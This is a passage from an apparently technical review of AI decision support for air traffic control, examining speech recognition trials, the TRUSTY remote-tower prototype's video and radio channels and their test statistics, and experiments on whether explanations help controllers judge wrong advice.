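Correcting errors was part of the problem. Without speech recognition, controllers tapped the strip while speaking, but with it they had to wait for the output and check it, which slowed some of them down. Two said that a missed command doubled the effort, because they had to notice the gap and then fill it. Others described a tendency to rely too much on the system when it worked well, which is automation bias. The system accepts an entry after ten seconds, so a controller who doesn't check it has in effect approved it. Ohneiser and colleagues suggest using eye tracking in future to confirm that controllers look at the output and to time their corrections. Without such data, it is hard to know how many wrong entries stayed on the strips.

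The controllers' trust in the software did not match its performance on call signs, where errors matter most. The Austrians rated its call-sign recognition 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than the Lithuanians did, although it had recognised slightly fewer of the Austrians' call signs.

The researchers also found a problem with multiple mode itself in the recordings. They had asked controllers to name the airport in every transmission, the safeguard that the SESAR Joint Undertaking recommends for coupled frequencies, but they counted 898 of 2,427 transmissions (37%) without the name. Some of these were harmless, such as a simple "bye". Some controllers said they kept closer to standard phrases when the software was helping them, which also makes them easier for pilots to understand.

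Nobody ordered a go-around or stopped a take-off in any of the 20 runs, so there is no evidence of how well the software recognises these urgent commands when a controller is under stress. Ground vehicles accounted for 12% of the traffic but 18% of the problems on the hand-corrected transcripts. Unlike TRUSTY, which transcribes pilots, the software processed only the controller's voice, so it could not have caught a pilot reading an instruction back incorrectly.

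The trial is more than four years old. Earlier DLR work in Frankfurt and Vienna suggested that controllers need a command recognition rate above 90%, which the system reached only when it processed the recordings later. Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues (2025), in *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding*, write that the technology has reached "pre-industry level" and "is about to enter operations". It does not seem to be used in multiple mode yet. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's description of the Bodø centre mentions electronic flight strips, a traffic display and weather data, but no speech recognition.

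## TRUSTY: a prototype that uses both video and radio

DLR's software processed only the controller's voice, and the Heathrow system processed only video. TRUSTY, an EU-funded research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, set out to give controllers both kinds of help on one screen. A camera can show a van on the runway but not whether it has permission to be there, and a pilot can report a danger by radio that no camera would pick up, such as low fuel.

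The EU paid the full cost of the project, just under €1 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *TRUSTY*, which lists the project as exploratory research. Mälardalen University in Sweden led it, with ENAC (the French civil aviation university in Toulouse), Sapienza University of Rome and the Italian consultancy Deep Blue as partners.

The original plan relied on video. CORDIS's *Trustworthy and transparent AI for remote digital towers* lists two tasks: watching taxiways for birds, drones, people and autonomous vehicles, and warning when an aircraft on approach or landing is out of line with the runway. The system would explain its warnings, in more or less detail depending on the controller's mental state. The partners later added radio speech and named the concept APSARA, for AI-Powered Situational Awareness for Remote Airfields. It would merge all the data into "a single, informative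 output". Brain signals and skin measurements would show how stressed or alert the controller was.

CORDIS describes APSARA's technology readiness level as "low" on a nine-step scale from a basic idea to a system proven in operation. The project's researchers expect any roll-out to begin at smaller airports.

The requirements came partly from a literature review, *Role of Multi-modal Machine Learning, Explainable AI and Human-AI Teaming* (Ahmed, Barua and colleagues, 2025), and partly from controllers. In January 2024 the project held an online workshop where controllers, regulators, researchers and companies discussed topics such as liability and how software should present its output (TRUSTY project, *Inside TRUSTY*, 2024). In later workshops, controllers asked for explanations that were not diluted with too much information.

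### From video to a red or green box

Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2025) describe the prototype as a proof of concept in *A Multimodal Approach for Enhancing Decision Support in Remote Digital Tower*. Its video detector is YOLO-World, an existing neural network. Most detectors are limited to a fixed list of classes, so engineers who want to add "moose" have to collect and label pictures of moose. YOLO-World is an "open-vocabulary" detector. Its developers trained it on large collections of pictures and text to match parts of a picture with the words that describe them. An engineer can type in a new word, and the network searches for regions that match it. The software converts the words into numbers once, in advance, so it has less to calculate for each frame.

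A pretrained network suits remote towers, where video for training is scarce and rarely public. Ahmed and colleagues mention no further training on airport pictures. The network has therefore probably learned to recognise trucks from pictures taken at street level, and may do worse with one a kilometre from a camera mast.

The remaining steps follow fixed rules. An engineer marks three zones in the picture: the runway, the taxiway and the sky. The software keeps a box only if the object belongs to a permitted class, lies in the right zone and has a high enough confidence score. It can also require the object to stay in view for a certain time. It then colours the box red for danger or green for no danger. The paper gives five examples:

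| Event | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft stopped on the runway | It has stood there for a set number of seconds | It is moving, at the runway's edge, or has stopped only briefly |
| Aircraft stops after landing | It has stood for a set time on the runway or where the taxiway begins | It keeps moving or goes around |
| Birds or drones | They are at the start of the runway | They are elsewhere or high in the sky |
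| Vehicle, animal or person | It is on the runway, moving or not | It has left the runway by a safety margin |
| Smoke or fire | Smoke is near the runway, or an aircraft is burning | Smoke is beyond a set distance |

None of the five covers an aircraft out of line with the runway, which was half of the original plan.

People can read and dispute these rules, which is an advantage over a network that learns for itself what counts as dangerous. For example, the first rule turns a stationary aircraft's box red after a time limit, whereas under EUROCAE's standard the box eventually disappears. With a limit of 15 seconds, a box on the Coast Guard aircraft at Haneda would have turned red about 25 seconds before the collision, if the detector had found the aircraft in the dark. But aircraft often have permission to line up and wait, and their boxes would turn red too. The paper doesn't give the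 prototype's limit. A short limit would repeat the problem that made Haneda's controllers distrust their warnings, and a long one would leave little time to act.

### From a pilot's message to a risk label

The radio channel has three stages. First, a speech recogniser called WhisperATC turns a pilot's message into text. WhisperATC is a version of OpenAI's Whisper trained further on real air traffic recordings from the ATCO2 project.

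Next, the software extracts the call sign, measurements such as altitude, and events such as engine failure. These help a second network, based on Google's language model BERT, label the message high-risk or low-risk. An occupied runway, low fuel or a mechanical fault counts as high risk, while a touch-and-go, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again for practice, is low risk.

Finally, two standard tools, LIME and SHAP, find the words that most influenced the label. LIME changes or removes words and measures how the result shifts. SHAP calculates how much each word contributes to the result in different combinations with the others. If a pilot reports wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can disrupt a landing, the screen highlights "wind" and "shear".

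The highlights are quick to read, but they explain only how the software labelled the transcript. If the speech recogniser transcribes the pilot's words incorrectly, the tools will highlight the mistaken words in the same way. A controller who saw "engine failure" highlighted might take this as confirmation that the pilot said it.

Real recordings of emergencies at remote towers are rare, so the team used a large language model to write more messages. Aviation experts and one controller checked them. According to the paper, the language model was not specialised in aviation and might need adjusting for this work.

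### One van on the runway

Suppose a van drives onto a runway without permission while an airliner is approaching. YOLO-World matches the van to the word "truck" and gives it a box and a confidence score. The score is high enough, trucks are a permitted class, and the box lies in the runway zone, so the rule for vehicles applies and the box turns red. The approaching aircraft may get a red box too.

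At this point, nobody has mentioned the van on the radio. Some seconds later, the airliner's pilot sees it, reports a vehicle on the runway and announces a go-around. WhisperATC transcribes the call, the next stage extracts the call sign and the occupied runway, and the classifier labels the message high-risk. The controller now sees a red box in the picture and a line of text with "vehicle" and "runway" highlighted.

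In Ahmed and colleagues' scenario, the system also compares the video with radio communications to recognise that the vehicle is unauthorised. But the detection procedure they publish takes only video as input, and its rule for vehicles doesn't check whether they have permission. A van on a routine runway inspection would get the same red box as an intruder. To tell them apart, the software would have to use what the controller had told the driver, but the radio stages in the paper are designed for pilots' messages. DLR's system, which extracts commands from the controller's speech, would be closer to what is needed.

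The pilot's report is still useful to a controller who is looking elsewhere, especially one watching two airports. But by the time it comes, the pilot has already seen the van and begun to climb away, so the alert mainly helps the controller deal with what happens next. The radio channel is more valuable for events that start in the cockpit, like an engine failure or a bird strike.

By the definition used so far, the prototype does not yet do multimodal machine learning across video and radio, because neither channel affects the other's result. For example, what a pilot says cannot change the colour of a box in the video. Ahmed and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include translating each kind of data into labels or text, aligning the data using rules, and using pretrained networks. The video channel is multimodal internally, because YOLO-World was trained on pictures and words together.

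### What the 98.29% measures

The team tested the video detector in the laboratory and reported a mean average precision of 98.29%. The score depends on how closely the detector's boxes have to match boxes that people drew by hand. The usual measure of this is intersection over union:

intersection over union = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one of them

Two identical boxes score 1, and two boxes that don't overlap score 0. The tester chooses a minimum score, often 0.5, and counts every box that reaches it as correct.

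With the 4K camera from the earlier example, a van 1,500 metres away is about 12 pixels long and five pixels high. If the detector puts its box one pixel too high, its box and the correct one share 12 × 4 = 48 pixels and together cover 72. The overlap score is therefore 0.67, above the 0.5 needed to pass. But that one-pixel error shifts the van's calculated position by about 30 metres. An overlap test can therefore miss position errors, which matter most for a runway alert.

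Mean average precision normally combines precision and recall. The tester ranks all boxes of one class by confidence and works down the list. Precision usually falls as the detector finds more of the real objects, and its average along the way is the average precision for that class. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over all classes. Many tests also average over several minimum overlaps between 0.5 and 0.95.

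TRUSTY's figure is simpler. It equals the plain average of the five precision values below:

| Minimum intersection over union | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.40% | 99.60% |
| 0.2 | 99.40% | 99.60% |
| 0.3 | 99.36% | 99.56% |
| 0.5 | 98.37% | 98.57% |
| 0.75 | 94.93% | 95.13% |

The three loosest limits raise the average, because at a limit of 0.1 a box can be badly misplaced and still pass. Without those three, the average would still be high, at 96.65%. The narrow test material is a bigger problem than the loose limits.

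All the figures come from a single video, with 992 hand-drawn boxes around trucks and 1,084 around aeroplanes. If one truck was in view the whole time at 25 frames per second, 992 boxes amount to about 40 seconds of film. A detector that finds the truck in one frame will nearly always find it in the next, so the 2,076 boxes are not independent trials. If they were, the recall of 98.57% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The video shows a few objects in one scene, so the test gives almost no idea of how recall would vary with another truck, another airport or rain.

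It does suggest that the detector was steady within that scene. The paper also gives standard deviations, apparently calculated over frames. At the loosest limit, they are consistent with a detector that found everything in most frames and nothing in about one in 250. A tracker could easily bridge those gaps if they were scattered through the video.

The table of rules covers animals, people, birds, drones and smoke, but the published test covers only trucks and aeroplanes. It also doesn't score the colours, so a perfectly placed box in the wrong colour would count as a success. A controller would act on the difference between red and green, and the colour depends on the zones, the time limits and the rules as well as the detector.

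Ahmed and colleagues write that their approach "ensures accurate detection" even in poor lighting or weather, but their test does not support this claim. The detection rules do not account for low light or hidden objects, among other conditions, and the paper lists fog, night and glare as future work.

### Eight radio messages

WhisperATC had a word error rate of 25.67%, or between two and three errors per ten words. DLR's live system had a rate of 9.8%, but its task was easier. WhisperATC had to process speech with radio noise, overlapping voices and many accents, and TRUSTY's paper doesn't describe a list of expected call signs like the one that helped DLR's software. If each word independently had a 25.67% chance of being wrong, only about 23% of five-word call signs would be fully correct. The paper doesn't report call-sign accuracy, so the actual figure may be higher or lower.

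The effect on the risk label is harder to predict because it depends on which words the recogniser gets wrong. A transcript can be missing several words and still contain "engine failure", but if those two words are wrong, the rest may look routine. Words that signal danger are rare in ordinary radio traffic, so a recogniser trained on that traffic has few examples of them in its training data. A separate error rate for these words would be more useful here than the overall rate.

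The team tested the risk classifier on very little data. It had 38 transcripts, used 30 for training and kept eight for the test:

| | Labelled high-risk | Labelled low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six high-risk messages | 5 | 1 |
| Two low-risk messages | 1 | 1 |

The classifier labelled six of the eight messages correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Precision and recall were both five out of six, or 83.33%. The paper says the classifier found 83.33% of high-risk cases "without missing any", but its table shows one miss. Software that labelled every message high-risk would also have been 75% accurate and would have missed no high-risk cases.

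Chance alone could produce five out of six from a very good classifier or a poor one. The exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recall rates, *p*, that are compatible with the result. At its lower end, a classifier would get five or six hits only 2.5% of the time:

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.36

At its upper end, a classifier would get five hits or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

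1 − p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.996

The true recall could therefore be from about 36% to 99.6%. The same method gives a range of about 1% to 99% for the low-risk messages, where one out of two was correct.

Even this calculation is valid only for a random sample of what pilots say over the radio, and the eight messages are not one. The team selected the transcripts, and the classifier's data included messages generated by the language model. The paper doesn't report how many of the eight were synthetic. If the same model generated both training and test messages, similar phrasing could have made the test easier. Written messages also lack the hesitations and unfinished sentences of a pilot in trouble.

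Three quarters of the test messages were high-risk, while nearly all messages at a real tower are routine. If pilots made 120 transmissions an hour, as controllers did in DLR's trial, and the classifier wrongly flagged one routine message in 100, the controller would get more than one false alarm an hour. The test included only two low-risk messages, too few to show whether the true false-alarm rate is anywhere near that low.

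The test shows that TRUSTY's stages can work together from transcript to label. But it used only eight messages, so the paper's descriptions of 83% as "a high score" and the results as promising are too generous.

The project continued after this test, so the figures above describe an early prototype and may not reflect its final state. ENAC tried the system with 17 controllers in a simulator in March 2025, although ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) stresses that the aim was not to measure their performance. CORDIS lists a validation report and a final results report, and Mälardalen University lists a paper from May 2026 by Islam, Veyrie and colleagues, *Challenges and Future Directions for AI-based Systems for Remote Digital Towers*. The full version of the TRUSTY project's *Report on the methodology of human–machine teaming with human and Multimodal HMI*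 (2025) is restricted, and the public short versions of several technical reports leave out material that the partners could publish or patent. These restrictions will make it harder for outside researchers to check the system.

### Joining the two channels

Ahmed and colleagues tested the video and radio channels separately and left combining them as future work. They suggest late fusion, in which each channel first produces its own result and the software then weighs the results according to the context. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average:

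combined score = w × video score + (1 − w) × radio score

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. If the detector gives a van on a foggy runway a confidence score of only 0.3, and a pilot's report gives a radio score of 0.9, the combined score with equal weights is 0.6. If the software detects the fog and lowers *w* to 0.2, the combined score rises to 0.78.

The same formula can suppress a correct alert. On a clear day the video score might be 0.9, but if no pilot has mentioned the van, the radio score is 0. Equal weights give 0.45, which would fall below an alert threshold of 0.5. The software has to treat radio silence as missing information, because pilots don't mention most of what happens on an airfield.

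A simpler approach is to raise an alert when either channel indicates a danger. This catches more intrusions but includes the false alarms from both channels. Requiring both to agree removes many false alarms, but a real alert is lost if either channel misses the danger. That would be a poor rule for runway intrusions, because a van that no pilot had seen, and so none had reported by radio, would never trigger an alert.

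How much a second channel helps depends on whether it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose that video misses 5% of intrusions and radio misses 10%. The second figure is very optimistic for pilots' reports, but it makes the arithmetic easy. If the failures are independent, both channels miss 5% × 10% = 0.5%, or one intrusion in 200. In general, though, the calculation is:

share missed by both = share missed by video × share of those that radio also misses

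If video misses 5% of intrusions and radio fails in 60% of those cases, both miss 3% of intrusions (5% × 60%), even though radio misses only 10% overall.

| Share of intrusions with no alert | Independent failures | Radio fails in 60% of the cases video misses |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 5% | 5% |
| Alert if either channel reports danger | 0.5% | 3% |
| Alert only if both report danger | 14.5% | 12% |

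Adding radio would remove nine out of ten missed intrusions if video and radio failed independently, but only four out of ten if their failures were linked. In the linked case, a manufacturer that multiplied the two miss rates would understate the remaining risk by a factor of six.

During an intrusion at an airport, the video and radio channels are more likely to fail together than independently. Fog that hides a van from the camera can also hide it from the pilot, who then has nothing to report. Darkness can have the same effect, as it did on the airliner's crew at Haneda. The two channels use different data, but both depend on the van being seen in visible light.

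Shared equipment can also make the video and radio fail together. One cut cable could stop both. If one computer runs both networks, a heavy load could slow the video and damage the transcripts, as an overloaded processor caused missing words in DLR's trial. In an emergency, several people are also likely to talk at once and drown each other out, as happened at LaGuardia. These are common-cause failures, and adding more software on the same equipment does not remove them.

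Radar would be a more independent source to pair with a camera, because it doesn't need light. In fog, a digital tower falls back on radar and voice communication, as a conventional tower does, according to NATS's *Digital towers questions answered* (2018). Radar has its own weaknesses, including the merged echoes at LaGuardia, but fog is unlikely to disable both sensors at once. Pilots' messages would add information that neither sensor can detect.

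Fusion also requires the software to match each message to the right event. A pilot may mention a van ten seconds after the camera first showed it, or may be talking about a different vehicle. TRUSTY's paper describes controllers who manage several remote airfields, so the message may concern a different airport from the one on camera. Controllers in DLR's trial often left out the airport's name. If the system attached a report to a runway at the wrong airport, it would create a false alarm there and might give no alert at the airport where the danger was.

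Researchers cannot learn how often video and radio both miss the same intrusion by testing them separately. They would have to run both on the same intrusions and count the ones that neither reports. If video misses 5% of intrusions, a trial with 1,000 staged intrusions would provide only about 50 cases for measuring how often radio reports what video misses.

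## Experiments on whether explanations help controllers

TRUSTY's researchers expect its coloured boxes and highlighted words to build controllers' trust by showing the reasons for an alert. But an explanation can make controllers trust a system without helping them notice when it is wrong, and few experiments have tested for that. Most of the evidence comes from simulated en-route control, where controllers keep cruising aircraft apart and usually have minutes to resolve a conflict, whereas the controller at LaGuardia had about 20 seconds.

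### Boxes, words, heatmaps and counterfactuals

A coloured box takes the least time to read. It shows where the danger is, and a controller who has learned the rules can infer the reason. But a red box around a van looks the same even if an engineer drew the runway zone in the wrong place, so the controller can't detect that error from the box alone.

Highlighted words depend on a score for each word. Suppose a pilot reports wind shear and the classifier gives the message a 90% probability of being high-risk. An engineer can remove words and run the classifier again. With invented figures, the results might be:

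| Words left in the message | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|
| Neither "wind" nor "shear" | 10% |
| "Wind" only | 15% |
| "Shear" only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who cooperate. It averages each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Wind" adds 5 percentage points if it comes first and 50 if "shear" is already there, while "shear" adds 30 or 75:

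score for "wind" = (5 + 50) ÷ 2 = 27.5

score for "shear" = (30 + 75) ÷ 2 = 52.5

The scores add up to 80 points, which is exactly the rise from 10% to 90%. A 15-word message has 32,768 combinations of words, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

LIME also removes words, but it then fits a simple formula to the results:

probability ≈ a + b × (1 if "wind" is present) + c × (1 if "shear" is present)

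The numbers *b* and *c* are the two words' scores. The fit gives more weight to versions of the message that are closer to the original. If each removed word halves a version's weight, the best fit gives "wind" 35 points and "shear" 60. If all versions had equal weight, LIME's scores would match SHAP's in this example. The scores therefore depend partly on the chosen weighting, although both methods rank "shear" first.

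Developers benefit most from these scores. If an airport's name scored highly, they would know that the classifier had learned something irrelevant from its training messages. An investigator could use the scores in the same way after an incident. A controller would probably gain little from knowing that "shear" scored 60 rather than 52.5.

The EU-funded project ARTIMATION built a heatmap that shows controllers a range of options for resolving en-route conflicts. A genetic algorithm finds the solutions. It starts with many possible sets of routes and scores each on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns the controller has to order. It keeps mostly the best sets, alters and combines them, and repeats the process. Without the heatmap, the display shows only the winning solution. The heatmap adds the routes the algorithm explored, in green where an aircraft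 stays more than seven nautical miles from the others and in red where it comes closer. A controller can see, for example, that an aircraft may continue straight ahead or turn left, and how late it can turn and stay in the green. The genetic algorithm does not learn from data, so trials of this heatmap are only indirect evidence about explaining a neural network.

A counterfactual describes what would have to change for the outcome to be different. One for a runway alert might be that the box would have stayed green if the van had been four metres further back. That could help a developer find a badly placed boundary, or an investigator work out how close the system came to raising an alert. ARTIMATION put counterfactuals into a storyboard, a series of pictures showing the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do after waiting until the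 last safe moment. A deadline could be useful in live work if the display shortened it to a few words, such as "go around within 15 seconds".

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, expect tower controllers to need very short explanations, such as colour-coded alerts, because they often have to act immediately. They also warn that text can distract controllers from the traffic. On that reasoning, a box or a deadline is suitable for use in the tower, while word scores and full counterfactuals are better suited to development, training and investigation.

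### Controllers who wanted less information

TAPAS, an earlier EU-funded project, tested explanations first in flow management, where staff match the expected number of flights to airspace capacity, and then in resolving conflicts between aircraft. After simulations with flow management staff, the SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that explainability was a key element in developing trust. The researchers' conclusions about conflict resolution were more cautious. In the slides *Explainability and Trust*, Cordero writes that "trust is more important for the operator than explanations". He found that decisions were often either self-explanatory or too complex to explain in real time. He wants explanations mainly during certification and training, where people build the trust they will later rely on.

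Both conclusions can be true if the value of an explanation depends on how much time the user has. Flow managers plan ahead and have time to study a chart, while a controller resolving a conflict must also watch other aircraft. Neither the announcement nor the slides give figures, so the size of any effect on trust is unknown.

ARTIMATION involved the same four partners as TRUSTY. CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI* reports that it also produced a tool for explaining flight delays, with 3D headsets among its displays. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes a first trial of the conflict tool, in which nine controllers compared the bare solution, the heatmap and the storyboard. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) describes a larger, later trial with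 21 people.

In interviews after the larger trial, all 11 experts preferred the bare solution, as did six of the ten students. Three students preferred the heatmap and one the storyboard. The experts found the bare solution quicker to use and closer to the tools they knew. Controllers complained that the heatmap could cover important information on the radar screen, and worried that someone studying the storyboard might lose track of other traffic. Many participants wanted to call up the tool only when they needed it.

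Some also worried about what would happen when the software disagreed with them. Students in particular said that a solution different from their own made them doubt themselves, while experts tended to assume that their own solution was better. The researchers did not report whether the controller or the software was right, so it is unclear whether the doubt was useful or harmful.

### What the heatmap changed

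Cartocci and colleagues almost certainly analysed the same trial, because the number, ages and jobs of the participants match. Seven of the 11 experts were instructors at ENAC, and the other four were former controllers working in research or training. The experts had an average of 15 years of operational experience, mostly en route. The ten students were about to leave ENAC for their first posts.

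For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second recording of the traffic and then studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would choose and filled in questionnaires. They also wore a headset that recorded brain signals, which the researchers used to calculate an index of workload and an index of acceptance. Cartocci and colleagues compared the heatmap with the bare solution and left out the storyboard.

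Their paper gives an effect size for each result, labelled "partial eta squared" throughout. The sums in their tables, however, match that label only for the acceptance index. The other three figures are plain eta squared, which is the heatmap's share of all the variation in the scores, including lasting differences between people. Partial eta squared leaves those differences out:

partial eta squared = variation due to the heatmap ÷ (variation due to the heatmap + unexplained variation within people)

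The fourth column below shows all four recalculated on this basis. The last column shows the same recalculation for the difference between experts and students, using the unexplained variation between people.

| Measure | p-value for the heatmap | Effect size as published | Partial eta squared, heatmap | Partial eta squared, expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (brain signals) | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
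| Willingness to use the tool | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Acceptance (brain signals) | 0.070 | 0.163 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Expected benefit to own work | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The heatmap affected workload slightly more than acceptance when both effect sizes are calculated with the same formula. The published figures make its effect on acceptance appear ten times as large as its effect on workload. Students were much more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to help them more, whichever display they saw. The heatmap's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups on any measure.

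Cartocci and colleagues conclude that the heatmap reduced workload and made people more willing to use the system. The workload result is better supported, but none of the heatmap results has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold that a common correction for multiple tests would set for four measures.

The result for willingness to use conflicts with the earlier paper. Both papers combine participants' answers to the same two questions, whether they wanted to use the tool in future and whether they liked its interface. Hurter and colleagues found that participants rated the bare solution significantly higher than the heatmap (p = 0.033). Cartocci and colleagues report the opposite, but their test (p = 0.048) shows only that the ratings differed, not which was higher. The interviews also favour the bare solution, so the heatmap's supposed advantage should not be relied on until somebody explains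 the discrepancy. The project's public data should make it possible to check this.

According to Hurter and colleagues, the experts' acceptance index, based on brain signals, was highest for the storyboard, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the same experts unanimously said they preferred the bare solution. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index captures an immediate reaction, while the stated preference also reflects experience and thoughts about practical use. Alternatively, the index may not measure acceptance of a tool very well.

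A lower workload is also hard to interpret without data on decisions. It might mean that a good explanation helped the controller understand the solution sooner, or that the controller accepted the solution without checking it. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measurements of speed, accuracy or errors, and they call the results exploratory and most relevant to en-route work. Participants also had only one conflict to think about, so the trial could not show whether studying a heatmap would make a controller miss something elsewhere.

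Stated trust did not differ significantly between the three displays, though students trusted the advice more than experts did. The explanations also did not clearly improve participants' stated understanding of how the software had produced its advice. Experts rated their understanding at an average of 4.0 out of 5 with the bare solution, 3.5 with the heatmap and 3.2 with the storyboard. Students' averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. Participants may have felt that there was less to understand in a simple display.

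### Two airfields in Toulouse

TRUSTY's trial in March 2025 was closer to remote tower work. Each of the 17 controllers handled simulated traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac, a large airport, using the radio to direct aircraft from pushback to take-off. At the same time, they supervised Muret-Lherm, a smaller airfield, where TRUSTY's software monitored the video and audio for events. They had no radio contact with the pilots at Muret.

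This is a good setting for studying automation bias, because a controller busy with departures at Blagnac has little time to scan Muret and should be strongly tempted to treat a lack of alerts as proof that all is well. The researchers could have staged an intrusion that the software missed and recorded whether the controller found it. But ENAC says the trial aimed to find out how transparency and explainability can foster trust, not to measure performance. Because the controllers could not speak to Muret's pilots, the trial also could not show whether an alert would have led to a timely instruction.

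ENAC gave no results in its announcement and promised to share the main findings later. CORDIS lists a validation report with a "qualitative and quantitative assessment" and a 2026 conference paper by Sara Kebir and colleagues. If those publications report high trust ratings, that would be an encouraging sign for acceptance, but it would not show that controllers trusted the right alerts.

The same distinction affects TRUSTY's plan to adjust its explanations to the controller's mental state, which CORDIS leaves to future research. One input is an acceptance index. If the index followed the same pattern as in ARTIMATION, the software might give experienced controllers the long explanations they had said they did not want.

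### When an explanation lowers trust

Controllers can also use an explanation to decide that a system is not good enough. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two programs direct simulated en-route traffic. The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Hawk follows rules and selects one instruction at a time, while Falcon calculates the best plans for several aircraft together. Each program's display marked the other aircraft that had influenced a decision, and Falcon's also showed its planned routes.

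These marks helped controllers find specific faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". They also could not understand why Hawk kept steering another aircraft that could have returned to its own route.

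Falcon's fuller display was harder to interpret. One comment was that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant, whereas Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". One controller described becoming more negative towards the program after seeing the same kind of mistake twice.

Declining trust was probably appropriate here, because the controllers had reasons that other professionals could check, though it might look like a failure by the standards of TAPAS or ARTIMATION. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. The controllers were also only watching, so none of them had to decide whether to follow an instruction. Finding faults is easier for an observer than for someone who is also controlling traffic.

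### Trust compared with appropriate reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, while appropriate reliance is accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice in practice. Suppose software gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right. One controller accepts all 100. Another checks each piece, accepting 80 of the 90 right ones and rejecting eight of the ten wrong ones.

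| | Accepts everything | Checks the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct responses in total | 90% | 88% |

When most advice is right, a controller who accepts it all without checking can score higher overall than one who checks. Researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong advice separately, and include enough wrong advice to measure how controllers respond to it. An explanation that makes controllers accept more of both kinds persuades them but doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

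Most trials with controllers have not measured whether explanations help. The exception in the next table is an experiment reported in *Ecological interface design* (2017), in which Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues deliberately inserted wrong advice.

| Trial | Liking | Stated trust | Workload | Correct acceptance or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | Feedback, no figures | Feedback, no figures | Not reported | Not reported |
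| ARTIMATION | Questionnaires, interviews and brain signals | Questionnaires and interviews | Brain signals | No; only whether people agreed with the advice |
| TRUSTY, March 2025 | Not stated | Yes, the main subject | Not stated | Not stated; performance was not the aim |
| Project Bluebird | Spoken comments | Spoken comments | No | No |
| Borst and colleagues | No | No; only agreement with each piece of advice | Self-rating | Yes |

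### What happened when the advice was wrong

The 16 participants in the experiment by Borst and colleagues were students and staff at Delft University of Technology. They knew the display from earlier experiments or courses, but none had worked as a controller. They supervised simulated en-route traffic while software suggested new headings and speeds. If they did not accept or reject a suggestion within 30 seconds, the software would carry it out. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that everyone received the same ones.

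Participants could select any aircraft and open a circular diagram of its possible headings and speeds. Each triangle on the diagram marked the combinations that would lead to a conflict with one nearby aircraft. In half of the scenarios, one aircraft transmitted a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The software used the false position for the diagram, and three of the four suggestions in each of these scenarios were wrong. The radar picture still showed the true position, so an attentive participant could notice that a triangle did not line up with its aircraft.

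Eight participants had extra help with this comparison. When they clicked on a triangle, the display highlighted the aircraft it belonged to, and when they pointed at an aircraft, the display highlighted its triangle. In complex traffic, this group was significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining the error (p = 0.046). They rejected somewhat more wrong advice than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

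Both groups often accepted wrong advice. Each participant received six wrong suggestions, and only three of the 16 rejected all or nearly all of them. Two of those three had the highlighting, and both had worked out for themselves that clicking the triangles first was the quickest way to check. One person in each group accepted every wrong suggestion.

The experiment's design partly explains this. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the software had given advice about it. Many pressed "accept" just to gain control and then did something else, so accepting the advice did not always mean they believed it. Borst and colleagues concluded that these counts were a poor measure of fault detection. A better trial would also score what participants did next.

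In simpler traffic with a fault, however, participants with the highlighting inspected more diagrams and took significantly longer to respond. Borst and colleagues suggest that the highlighting showed them solutions other than the one offered, which gave them more reasons to take over. They see a tension between giving people more insight and expecting them to follow a single piece of advice. En-route controllers may have time to consider alternatives, but a few extra seconds could matter a great deal on a runway.

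Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested software that suggested solutions to conflicts, along with a display of the vertical traffic situation. Both tools improved performance and situational awareness among novices and professional controllers, even when the advice was imperfect. This is more encouraging than the Delft result, but overall performance does not measure how often people caught a wrong suggestion.

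The Delft display could expose a fault because it let people compare the software's data with an independent source, the radar picture. ARTIMATION's heatmap alone would not have done so. If an aircraft's position were wrong, the algorithm would colour the wrong areas green, and the explanation would look as convincing as before. TRUSTY's highlighted words have the same weakness when the transcript is wrong. A button that replayed the pilot's call would let the controller check the transcript, though this would take a few seconds.

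A coloured box does better in this respect because it is drawn over the object in the picture. If the picture is clear and current, the controller can look inside a red box and see whether it contains a van or a shadow. When the detector misses the van, however, it draws no box, so there is no output to explain. Showing boxes around everything the software is tracking might make an unmarked van stand out, but the controller would still have to be looking at that part of the runway.

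## Systems that measure the controller's workload and fatigue

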